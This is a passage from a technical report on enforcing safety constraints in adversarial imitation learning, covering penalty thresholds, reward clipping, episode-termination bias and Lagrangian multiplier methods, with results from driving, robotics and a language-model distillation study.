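A penalty would be expected to reduce the events it penalises. The other improvements are more informative, because a penalty could easily have made the driving less human. There are two plausible reasons why it didn't. First, a car that has crashed or left the road no longer follows the recorded route, and in dense traffic it disturbs the cars around it, so preventing the mistake improves imitation for the rest of the rollout. Second, the penalty makes explicit in training that human drivers avoid these states, which is only implicit in the recordings.

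These results show that a tuned penalty reduced violations on one stretch of road, but not that it met the formal problem's requirement of eliminating them.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they describe as showing that reward augmentation preserves GAIL's convergence guarantees. It concerns the constrained problem. Let Σ be the set of occupancy measures that are zero on U and that all the cars share. The theorem states that alternating between critic and policy converges to the solution of

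minimise over ρ in Σ: ∫ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a))² ds da

which is the allowed occupancy measure closest to the expert's. If the demonstrations satisfy the constraints, this is the expert's own occupancy measure. If they include forbidden pairs, the learned policy leaves those pairs out. If the recorded drivers have different styles, the shared policy learns an average of them.

The proof starts from earlier convergence results for the unconstrained problem and adds a convexity argument. If two occupancy measures are zero on U, so is any weighted average of them, so restricting the search to Σ creates no new obstacles to convergence. This part of the proof is sound for forbidden sets of any shape.

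The theorem has three premises, and a footnote in the paper concedes that they may not hold exactly in practice.

The assumption that the critic and the policy can represent any function did not hold in the experiments. The 2020 paper describes policies that draw acceleration and turn rate from a normal distribution, so they cannot rule out hard braking. If a policy's mean acceleration is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 m/s², it has about a 0.13% chance of braking harder than 3 m/s² at each step. Over 200 independent steps, the chance of doing so at least once is about 24%. Training can reduce this chance by narrowing the distribution, but cannot eliminate it.

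The proof assumes that the critic D reaches its optimum in every round, and it takes that optimum to be proportional to ρ_E − ρ_π. This requires a limit on the critic's overall size, because otherwise doubling D would double the objective and there would be no maximum. In the 2020 account, training instead penalised the critic for having too steep a gradient, which leads to a different optimum. The critic also only approached that optimum, because it trained for a limited time on a limited sample.

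The premise that each policy update improves the objective while staying inside Σ matters most for safety, because it assumes the policy already obeys the constraint. The algorithm has no step that keeps the policy inside Σ. It takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on the imitation reward minus a finite penalty, and that step can lead to any policy the network can represent.

Suppose a car can pass a queue by driving on the shoulder for 5 steps, at a penalty of 1 per step, and then earns 0.1 more imitation reward on each of the next 100 steps. Without discounting, the penalties total 5 and the extra reward totals 10, so the penalised objective favours driving on the shoulder, even though the constrained problem forbids it.

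The theorem thus shows that imitation can still converge if something else enforces the constraint, such as a direct restriction on the policy's actions, but not that RAIL's penalty enforces it. Under ideal conditions, and with an expert who never violates the constraint, the penalty is unnecessary. It is useful when those conditions fail, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Later driving methods without a discriminator

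Two later driving methods combine imitation with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but neither is adversarial. Their imitation terms compare the policy directly with the recordings, so the balance between imitation and penalty doesn't shift as a discriminator learns. Their results are therefore good evidence about penalties in general but weaker evidence for GAIL.

| Method | Imitation term | Adversarial? | Added reward or penalty |
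|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL (2017) | Critic's score | Yes | Reward for each step survived, or for speed |
| RAIL (2019) | Critic's score | Yes | Penalties for collisions, off-road driving and hard braking |
| BC-SAC (2022) | Probability of the expert's actions | No | Graded penalties near other vehicles and road edges |
| RTR (2023) | Distance from the recorded path | No | −1 for a collision or leaving the road |

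BC-SAC, which Lu and colleagues proposed and compared with MGAIL, adds behavioural cloning to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its collision penalty starts when another vehicle is within 1 metre and grows as the gap closes. The off-road penalty starts 1 metre inside the road edge. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a penalty that applied only at the moment of a collision or road departure.

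The table shows results for methods trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios. A failure is a 10-second run with at least one collision or road departure, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (adversarial, no penalty) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
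| Penalty without imitation | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. Across all scenarios it did no better, and it covered less distance. A car can avoid penalties by making less progress, and neither penalty discourages that. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went further with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

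They also sorted a sample of 40 failures from each method by type. MGAIL had 16 side-on scrapes and 8 road departures, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit collision penalty. BC-SAC more often collided because it entered the wrong lane or merged badly (7 cases to none), and was more often hit by another vehicle after departing from the recorded route (15 cases to 6). The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which probably exaggerates the number of collisions of this last kind. The two methods also imitate in different ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

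Zhang and colleagues began their method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), with a hard constraint. The policy had to stay as close as possible to human driving while keeping its expected reward at or above zero. Since the only reward was −1 for an infraction, this allowed no infractions. To solve the problem, they replaced the constraint with a fixed penalty weight, and they acknowledge that this is a relaxed constraint or penalty method. They trained on highway recordings and on artificial scenarios with rare events, such as another car suddenly cutting in.

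| Training | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Off-road, ordinary traffic | Collisions, rare events | Position error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 2.48% | 12.13% | 4.98 m |
| Penalty only | 0.23% | 0.20% | 4.26% | 56.92 m |
| RTR, recordings only | 0.38% | 0.49% | 9.60% | 5.05 m |
| RTR, recordings and rare events | 0.38% | 0.20% | 3.61% | 5.16 m |

The penalty barely reduced realism when combined with imitation, but cars trained with the penalty alone slowed down unnaturally. The last two rows show that the penalty's effect depended heavily on the training scenarios. When the policy trained on the recordings alone, the penalty reduced collisions in rare events only from 12.13% to 9.60%. Most of the improvement came from adding scenarios in which the policy was likely to collide and could learn from the penalty. Collisions also fell from 11.8% to 5.0% in types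 of rare event that were absent from training.

A heavier penalty did not bring the rate closer to zero. In rare events it was 3.61% with a weight of 1, the same with a weight of 5, and 3.82% with a weight of 10, a difference well within the margin of error. The discount factor may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues used 0.79 with steps of half a second, so a collision five seconds ahead counted only about 9% as much as an immediate one. In some scenarios, the car may also have had no way to avoid a collision.

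## How large a penalty has to be

Even the largest penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried, 10, may have been too small. The required size depends on how much reward a violation can bring, how long after the mistake the penalty arrives, and how much reward a safe policy can still earn.

### A finite penalty that is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty enforces a hard constraint exactly. The designer chooses a set of failure states, and the agent receives the penalty w once, on entering that set, and no reward afterwards. They show that whenever w exceeds a threshold w*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

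In discrete time, the threshold is

w* = [ M(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (M′ − m)/γ − V_min ] / γᴺ

- N is the largest number of steps for which any policy can put off failure after leaving the kernel.
- M is the highest reward per step outside the kernel.
- M′ is the highest reward for a state-action pair that leads outside the kernel, and m is the lowest reward for a pair that leads to a state inside it.
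- V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel.

The formula comes from comparing the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it. A policy that has left the kernel collects at most M per step and pays the penalty within N steps, so its return from then on is at most

M(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − wγᴺ

The best safe policy earns at least V_min. The step that leaves the kernel may itself bring more reward than a safe step, at most M′ compared with at least m. Leaving is therefore a mistake whenever

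M′ + γ[M(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − wγᴺ] < m + γV_min

and solving this for w gives the threshold.

The last step of the proof compares any policy that leaves the kernel with one that copies it until just before it leaves and then acts safely. Both receive the same reward up to that point, and the inequality implies that the safe one receives more afterwards. So no policy that leaves the kernel can be optimal. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so it doesn't change their ranking, and the best of them is optimal overall. Raising w further only lowers the returns of policies that fail.

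The table gives the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1 when the worst-case safe return is 0.

| Discount factor | Steps to failure | Share of the penalty left after discounting | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 90% | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 61% | 68 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5% | 2,147 |

The braking car from earlier shows how to find N. If its top speed is 20 metres per second and it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it can delay an unavoidable crash by at most 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and the same range of rewards, a penalty of 31 is enough.

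A delayed penalty has to be much larger because discounting shrinks it exponentially. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one unavoidable failure leads to another, penalising the earlier one is better. If a program can detect within 10 steps that a crash has become unavoidable, and applies the penalty and ends the episode at that point, the penalty threshold for γ = 0.9 falls from 2,147 to 23.

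Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.79. If the imitation reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the collision happens ten steps (five seconds) after the mistake, the formula gives a penalty of 60. That is well above the 10 they tried, but it doesn't show that 10 was too small.

### Sufficient, not minimal

The formula combines the highest reward outside the kernel, the longest possible delay and the worst safe state. These may never occur together, so a much smaller penalty can be enough. If a violation never brings more reward than a safe alternative, any positive penalty is enough, as in the van example, where braking and crashing earned the same reward.

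Massiani and colleagues show how much the reward matters with a simplified satellite, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. They computed the best policy for several rewards, with γ = 0.6:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | Any positive penalty |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a charge for using the thruster | At least 136 |

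A satellite near the target distance earns reward even when it is moving too fast to avoid failure, so the penalty has to cancel that reward. A reward that decreases with speed and thrust makes some safe states unattractive, because returning to the target requires both. Rewards in these two cases were about 1 per step, but the penalty had to be more than a hundred times as large.

A discount factor closer to 1 usually lowers the threshold, but not always. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. Crossing takes 5 time units and falling takes 1. The formula gives the exact threshold here. With a horizon of about 0.2 time units, the penalty has to exceed 59, because it applies only when the robot hits the ground and is heavily discounted by then. At 1.5 time units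 the threshold falls to about 4.2. It then rises towards 6 as the horizon grows, because the penalty has to outweigh both the full loss of 5 from crossing and the gain of 1 from falling.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes that the policy starts inside the viability kernel. If it starts outside, a penalty can only change the timing of failure. With discounting, the policy usually delays the crash, which may or may not make it less severe.

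The dynamics must also be deterministic. Suppose an action brings 1 more unit of reward than the safe alternative but has a probability p of causing failure. A penalty w outweighs the gain only if it exceeds 1/p, which is 100 for a 1% risk and 10,000 for a 0.01% risk. If actions with arbitrarily small risks still bring the extra reward, no finite penalty rules out all of them. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no policy can, they recommend limiting the risk instead, although a fixed penalty is poorly suited to constraints that tolerate some risk.

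The time to failure must have an upper limit, because discounting would shrink the penalty to almost nothing if a policy could postpone failure indefinitely. Any system with finitely many states meets this condition, but many continuous models don't. Massiani and colleagues give the example of honeybees, which slow down as they approach a surface. In a standard model of this behavior, the bee never touches the surface. Real bees land because they extend their legs. So a model can be accurate enough for control but wrong about how long failure takes.

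Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, and training a neural network rarely finds one. A network also shares its parameters across states, so an update that lowers its value estimate for a crash can change its estimates for safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for suboptimal policies.

GAIL's optional entropy term causes a related problem because it rewards randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result to training with an entropy term and finds that, above a finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is the one the constrained problem requires, though less likely actions can still be unsafe. For a single decision between a safe and a forbidden action with equal imitation rewards, the best policy chooses the forbidden one with probability 1/(1 + exp(w/λ)), where w is the penalty and λ is the weight of the entropy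 term. With λ = 0.5 and w = 2, that is 1.8%. A larger penalty lowers this probability but never to zero.

### When the imitation reward keeps changing

The theorem also requires a fixed reward with upper and lower limits. An imitation reward is fixed only within a round of training, and its formula may have no upper limit. The calculation below, which is this report's own, shows the effect in a simple case with one state and two actions.

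Suppose an expert driver exceeds the speed limit on 10% of steps, and the designer wants a policy that never does. Suppose also that speed has no effect on later states. Let x be the probability that the policy speeds, and let w be the penalty each time it does.

Suppose first that imitation minimises the squared distance between occupancy measures, which is the problem that Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach in their convergence theorem for RAIL. With the penalty added, training minimises

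(0.1 − x)² + (0.9 − (1 − x))² + wx = 2(0.1 − x)² + wx

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 0.1 − w/4, so the policy stops speeding completely at w = 0.4.

GAIL without the entropy term instead minimises twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus wx. With an ideal discriminator, the minimum is where

log((0.1 + x)/x) − log((1.9 − x)/(1 − x)) = w

The left-hand side is GAIL's reward for speeding minus its reward for obeying the limit. At the minimum, this difference exactly equals the penalty.

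| Penalty w | Speeding under squared distance | Speeding under GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 7.1% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04% |

Under GAIL, no penalty is large enough to eliminate speeding. As the policy speeds less often, almost all speeding comes from the expert, so D approaches 1 for speeding and the reward −log(1 − D) grows without limit. With w = 2, once the policy speeds on fewer than 0.8% of steps, the next discriminator's extra reward for speeding exceeds 2, and training makes speeding more likely again. Under squared distance, the extra reward for speeding is 4(0.1 − x), which is at most 0.4.

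The choice of reward formula can therefore determine whether a finite penalty is enough. If log D replaces GAIL's formula, the extra reward for speeding is at most 0.75, and any larger penalty stops it. But if the expert never takes the safe action, such as braking in the van example, log D gives that action a reward of −∞. V_min then has no lower limit, and the threshold formula gives no finite value. The AIRL reward can cause both this problem and GAIL's.

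If the expert never speeds, both objectives give x = 0 without a penalty. GAIL is harder to constrain when the demonstrations contain the forbidden behaviour, because the penalty has to overcome a discriminator that increasingly rewards that behaviour. Demonstrations can contain violations that nobody noticed, so a designer who assumes a perfect expert may choose a penalty that is too small.

### Clipping the reward

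A real discriminator's rewards are finite, but the designer doesn't know their limits in advance, and the limits can change during training. Clipping the imitation reward to a fixed range sets limits that hold in every round, so a single penalty can satisfy the formula for every discriminator that training might produce.

In the speeding example, suppose the training program keeps 1 − D at or above 0.01. The reward for speeding is then at most log(100) = 4.6. A policy that never speeds earns 0.64 for obeying the limit, so a penalty above 3.96 eliminates speeding. If the minimum is 10⁻⁸ instead, the penalty has to exceed 17.8. With a lower cap on the reward, a smaller penalty is enough, but every pair whose reward would otherwise exceed the cap gets the same reward, even if the expert visits some of them much more often than others.

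When failures are delayed, the required penalty depends more on the sign of the clipped reward than on the width of its range. The thresholds below assume γ = 0.99, ten steps to failure, and the lowest return a safe policy can get within each range.

| Range of the imitation reward | Lowest possible safe return | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 127 |
| −10 to 0 | −1,000 | 1,117 |
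| −10 to 10 | −1,000 | 1,244 |

A policy that earns −10 on every step forever has a discounted return of −1,000. Failure would end those losses, so the penalty for failing has to be larger than 1,000.

The program also has to clip the imitation reward before it subtracts the penalty. If it subtracts a penalty of 1,000 first and then clips the result to between −10 and 10, the penalty lowers the reward by at most 20.

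### When a crash ends the episode

Many simulators stop an episode after a crash, and standard code then counts all later rewards as zero. Suppose the imitation reward is −1 on every step, 200 steps remain, and there is no discounting. Driving safely to the end earns −200. Crashing immediately, with a penalty of 100, earns about −100. The policy that maximises reward therefore crashes, and the penalty would have to be about 200 to prevent it. (With γ = 0.99, the remaining steps cost about 87, and 100 is enough.)

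Kostrikov and colleagues identified this bias in adversarial imitation in 2018. They pointed out that rewards can easily be negative early in training under the AIRL formula, because the discriminator can readily distinguish an untrained policy from an expert. Policies then learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. A penalty for crashing is least effective at this stage, when crashes are also most common.

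The three reward formulas differ even when the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 for every pair. With 200 steps left and no discounting:

| Reward | Total for the remaining steps | Penalty needed to deter an immediate crash |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 139 | None |
| log D | −139 | More than 139 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | Any positive penalty |

GAIL's usual reward therefore discourages crashes that end an episode, whatever the demonstrations contain. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with each episode ending if the robot fell. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and used no demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. So a high score or a low crash rate from GAIL on such a task may be due in large part to the sign of the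 reward.

The same positive reward is harmful when a task should end quickly. In one example, the expert takes two steps to reach a goal. Another policy takes the first step, goes back, and repeats it before reaching the goal. With an ideal discriminator and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the longer one earns 2.44. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, GAIL with this reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

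Their remedy lets the discriminator learn a reward for the time after an episode has ended. The program adds an artificial final state to the recordings and the rollouts, and the policy keeps collecting that state's reward as if the episode had continued. If the final state also earns −1 per step, crashing no longer lets the policy avoid negative rewards, so any positive penalty is enough to deter crashing.

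A penalty is still necessary because every episode that ends leads to the same artificial state, whether the policy completed the task or crashed. If the expert's episodes end in success, the discriminator learns that reaching this state is typical of the expert, so ending in a crash looks typical too. The remedy discourages crashes more reliably in tasks where the expert's episodes never end early.

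### Penalties that are too large

The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty. In practice, Massiani and colleagues warn, a very large penalty can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different way to enforce constraints, adds that large penalties make gradient estimates noisier and can make policies too cautious.

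The gradient estimate is noisy because the large penalty occurs so rarely. Suppose a policy crashes in one episode out of 1,000, the penalty is 1,000, and each update uses 100 episodes. The true average penalty is 1 per episode, but about 90% of updates contain no crash. In most of the rest, a single crash raises the average to 10 per episode. The gradient estimate therefore contains no information about crashes in most updates and a very strong signal in a few. That signal may discourage harmless actions that came before the crash.

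Rescaling the reward can make this worse. Some training programs divide the total reward by its standard deviation to keep updates at a steady size. If 1% of steps incur a penalty of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 100, and a difference of 1 in the imitation reward shrinks to 0.01. The policy then learns mainly to avoid the penalty and hardly learns to imitate.

When the dynamics are random, a large penalty can make too much caution optimal. Suppose driving earns a reward of 1 and carries a 0.01% chance of a crash at each step, while staying parked earns nothing and is safe. Ignoring what happens after a crash, driving is optimal if the crash penalty is below 10,000, and staying parked is optimal above that. A hard constraint against crashing also requires the car to stay parked, but a designer who wanted a useful driving policy would probably choose a different constraint.

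The experimental evidence for harm is weaker than these arguments suggest. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues tested different penalties on a task where a policy balances a double pendulum while keeping its total safety cost within a budget of 40. Once an episode exceeds the budget, the policy receives the penalty at each step instead of the task reward.

| Penalty | Average task score | Average safety cost |
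|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 |

A penalty of 1,000 gave the best score. Penalties of 10,000 and above produced more outlying episodes, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, but they describe the differences as small. A penalty of 0 worked fairly well because a policy that exceeds the budget already loses all its later task reward.

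Without a reliable way to calculate the threshold, researchers usually search for a weight or try widely spaced values. Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched for RAIL's weights and settled on 2,000 and 1,000. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used weights of 1 and 1,000 as baselines.

### Letting the penalty go to infinity

Some penalties enforce a constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. *CSPO* gives the example of a quadratic penalty on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit. Suppose violating a hard constraint with probability x brings an extra reward of gx. With a linear penalty wx, the best x is 0 as soon as w exceeds g. With a quadratic penalty ρx², the best x is g/(2ρ), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches 0, because the penalty is smaller than the extra reward when x is small enough. The total of RAIL's "smooth" penalty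 is still proportional to how often the car is near the edge of the road, so it isn't of this kind.

Sootla and colleagues also proved that, for systems with randomness, the best achievable return converges to that of an infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. They proved that any policy with a finite cost in that problem satisfies the constraint with probability 1. These results don't guarantee that the best policy for a particular finite penalty is safe.

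Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, adapted this approach to language models. They trained a small model, the student, to solve mathematics problems while staying close to the reasoning of a larger model, the teacher. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each token (a word or part of a word) has a cost, which is higher when the teacher assigns the token a lower probability. Under the constraint, the average cost so far must not exceed a limit d at any point in the answer. If it does, the student receives −n instead of the reward.

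The constraint applies to the running average cost at every token, so a student can't make up for a bad step with easy text later. Suppose one two-token answer has costs of 1 and 1, and another has costs of 2 and 0. Their totals are equal, so a fixed weight on total cost penalizes both equally. With a limit of d = 1, however, the second answer violates the constraint at its first token.

Zimmer and colleagues proved that the best achievable return converges as n goes to infinity, and that an optimal policy in the limit satisfies the constraint with probability 1 if its return is finite. Its return is finite if some policy can satisfy the constraint. If none can, every policy has a return of −∞, and the theorem doesn't apply.

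The experiments used n = 20, which is more than an ideal learner needs, by the reasoning behind Massiani and colleagues' theorem. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the dynamics are deterministic, and there is no discounting. An answer within the limit earns at least 0, and one that exceeds it earns a negative reward. So as long as the student can continue without exceeding the limit, any positive n makes a violation the worse choice.

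Zimmer and colleagues report that nearly 100% of answers satisfied the constraint during training, but only about 80% did on test problems. They attribute the drop to differences between the training and test problems. The table gives the test results for each pair of student and problem set, using a limit of ln 2, which requires the teacher's probabilities for the tokens so far to have a geometric mean of at least 1/2.

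| Training | Qwen2.5, MATH | Llama 3.2, MATH | Qwen2.5, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no constraint | 29% | 14% | 1% |
| Looser limit, ln 4 | 81% | 57% | 84% |
| Same limit as in the test, ln 2 | 87% | 63% | 60% |

The constraint made a large difference, and with the looser limit, students gave about as many correct answers as those trained without the constraint, or more. But even when training and testing used the same limit, between 13% and 40% of test answers exceeded it. A larger n would probably not have helped much, because nearly all training answers already complied, so the student would rarely have incurred the penalty. Like many policy networks, a language model gives every token some probability, so it cannot rule out violations. The teacher's probabilities are fixed, whereas in adversarial imitation the reward for a violation can grow as violations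 become rarer.

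## Raising and lowering the penalty during training

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to choose its size before training starts. With a multiplier, the designer sets a limit on the policy's average cost, and the training program adjusts the penalty weight to try to meet it. The program raises the weight when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This suits expected-cost constraints with a positive limit, where a fixed penalty usually leaves the policy either above the limit or needlessly far below it.

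### From a cost limit to a multiplier

Let J(π) be the policy's expected total cost and d the limit. V is still the GAIL objective. The constrained problem is

minimise over π, maximise over D: V, subject to J(π) ≤ d

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective, using a multiplier μ ≥ 0. (Most papers write λ, which here already stands for the entropy weight.)

L = V + μ(1 − γ)(J(π) − d)

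The factor 1 − γ puts the cost on the same scale as V, which uses occupancies that add up to 1.

Suppose μ always takes the value that makes L largest. If J(π) is above d, L grows without bound as μ grows, so a policy over the limit can never minimise it. If J(π) is below d, L is largest at μ = 0, and the extra term disappears. Minimising L with μ chosen this way is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. At the solution, either J(π) equals d or μ is zero.

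Since (1 − γ)J(π) is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)c(s,a), the terms of L that depend on the policy are

Σ ρ_π(s,a)[log(1 − D(s,a)) + μc(s,a)] − λH(π)

Apart from the entropy term, lowering this sum means maximising the total of the reward

r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)) − μc(s,a)

This is reward augmentation with μ as the penalty weight. Only the rule for changing μ is new. The derivative of L with respect to μ is proportional to J(π) − d, so a gradient step that raises L is

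μ ← max(0, μ + α(J(π) − d))

where α is a learning rate.

In the earlier example, the expert speeds on 10% of steps. For each limit, the table gives the value the multiplier must reach for an ideal learner to just meet it.

| Limit on the share of steps spent speeding | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0 |
| 5% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 1.75 |
| 0.1% | 3.97 |
| 0 | No finite value |

A designer could hardly guess 0.43 in advance. The update rule reaches it by trial, if training settles down.

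In practice, training cannot find the best μ for every policy, so it alternates small steps on the policy and on μ. In theory, the order of the two optimizations doesn't matter if policies can take any form and at least one keeps its cost strictly below the limit. This is because the GAIL objective with an ideal discriminator is convex in the occupancy measure, and the cost is linear in it. Neural networks don't guarantee this convexity.

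### One round of training

Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, add such a multiplier to GAIL. Before training, they set the limit to the average total cost of the expert's recorded episodes. Each training round then has six steps.

1. Run the policy for 2,000 time steps, record the cost of each step, and compute its imitation reward from the discriminator.
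2. Estimate two advantages for each recorded action. The reward advantage A_r is how much more imitation reward the action brings than the policy usually earns from that state, and the cost advantage A_c is the same for cost. The estimates come from two value networks, which predict future reward and future cost.
3. Update the policy with trust region policy optimisation, making actions with a high A_r − μA_c more likely.
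4. Update both value networks to reduce their squared prediction errors.
5. Update the discriminator as in GAIL.
6. Update the multiplier by comparing the policy's average cost per episode with the limit.

Many papers call the value networks critics, but RAIL's critic is a discriminator, not a value network. A single network could predict the penalised reward, but its predictions would be out of date whenever μ changed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate networks for reward and cost for this reason. In adversarial imitation, separate networks also mean that changes in the discriminator don't directly disturb the cost predictions, because the cost function never changes.

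The multiplier starts at 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.05. On PointGoal1, a task in which a simple simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, the expert's average cost is 51.1 per episode. If the policy's average cost is 58.4, the update gives

μ = 0.01 + 0.05 × (58.4 − 51.1) = 0.375

In the next round, each violating step loses 0.375 of reward. If the policy's cost then falls to 50.0, the multiplier falls to 0.375 − 0.055 = 0.32.

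The size of these steps depends on the optimiser. Shao and colleagues' pseudocode shows this plain rule, but they report using Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. If a policy exceeds the limit by 392, the plain rule raises the multiplier from 0.01 to about 19.6 in one step. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the excess, so it raises the multiplier only to 0.06. At 0.05 per round, the multiplier would take almost 400 rounds to reach 19.6.

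### Where the limit comes from

LGAIL, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines GAIL with a multiplier, but the designer has to supply the limit. Shao and colleagues consider cases where the designer can measure the cost but doesn't know how much is acceptable. For example, an electric vehicle may have a battery temperature sensor, but the designer may not know the safe range. Shao and colleagues assume the expert stayed within the unknown limit, and require the policy's expected cost to be no higher than the expert's.

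A perfect copy of the expert would meet this limit with a multiplier of zero. As in risk-sensitive GAIL, the limit is loose if the expert is careless.

Shao and colleagues propose three methods:

- **Plain multiplier (CCIL):** This is the six-step procedure above.
- **Multiplier tuned by meta-gradient (MALM):** The program splits each batch of rollouts, using 70% for the usual updates and 30% to adjust the multiplier again.
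- **Alternating steps (CVAG):** This method has no multiplier. If the policy's average cost is within the limit, the program takes a step that increases the imitation reward. Otherwise it takes a step that reduces the cost and ignores imitation.

The extra adjustment in MALM reduces the average of (A_r − μc)² over the held-out steps. When the cost is always 0 or 1, the μ that minimizes this average is the mean reward advantage of the violating steps. The adjustment therefore moves the penalty towards the amount that cancels the gain from a typical violation. However, the formula doesn't include the cost limit, so it can lower the multiplier even while the policy's cost is above it.

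CVAG behaves like a penalty that switches between zero and infinity. It keeps no record of past violations, so it returns to imitation as soon as the cost is within the limit. But each update to reduce cost can undo some of what the policy has learned by imitation.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, present a later method that also alternates but isn't adversarial. It follows each imitation step with several steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On a simulated racing task, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, about a sixth of the share with a penalty at its best weight. Lap times matched those of unconstrained imitation. Cao and Borrelli attribute the gain to the data the policy collects during training, because the conditions of their mathematical analysis don't hold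 in racing. The method also takes more computation.

### Results on twelve tasks

Shao and colleagues' 2024 experiments used six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, and six simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks. Each step that breaks a constraint counts as one violation. In Safety Gym, violations include entering a hazardous area or pressing the wrong button. For the other six tasks, the researchers set limits on speed, action size or contact forces. The experts were policies trained with constrained reinforcement learning, and each supplied ten recorded episodes. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds.

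Excess cost is the amount by which a policy's average cost per episode exceeds the expert's, measured over the last 100 rounds of training. The averages in the last column weight all twelve tasks equally.

| Method | Tasks with no excess cost | Largest excess cost | Average share of the expert's task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5 | 393 | 57% |
| GAIL | 0 | 392 | 83% |
| LGAIL | 4 | 13.3 | 70% |
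| Plain multiplier | 5 | 10.6 | 73% |
| Meta-gradient | 6 | 13.3 | 75% |
| Alternating steps | 7 | 4.7 | 65% |

GAIL earned the most reward but exceeded the expert's cost on every task. The four constrained methods removed the largest excesses, but each still exceeded the limit on at least five tasks. IQ-Learn, an imitation method without a discriminator or a cost constraint, stayed within the limit on nine tasks but never earned more than 36% of the expert's reward.

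The next table shows the excess cost on four tasks, with the share of the expert's reward in brackets.

| Task | Expert's cost | GAIL | LGAIL | Plain multiplier | Meta-gradient | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 392 (95%) | 1.1 (52%) | 0 (44%) | 0 (81%) | 0 (53%) |
| PointGoal1 | 51.1 | 7.3 (95%) | 9.0 (95%) | 9.6 (94%) | 0 (95%) | 0 (87%) |
| Ant | 653.2 | 242 (96%) | 0 (77%) | 10.6 (80%) | 0 (86%) | 4.7 (78%) |
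| CarButton1 | 196.6 | 18.0 (61%) | 13.3 (59%) | 1.3 (58%) | 13.3 (52%) | 0 (42%) |

The clearest success was on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The plain multiplier eliminated an excess of 392 over the cost limit, but the policy then earned less than half of the expert's reward. The constraint doesn't explain this shortfall, because the expert earned its full reward under the same limit. The meta-gradient version also stayed within the limit and earned almost twice as much reward as the plain multiplier.

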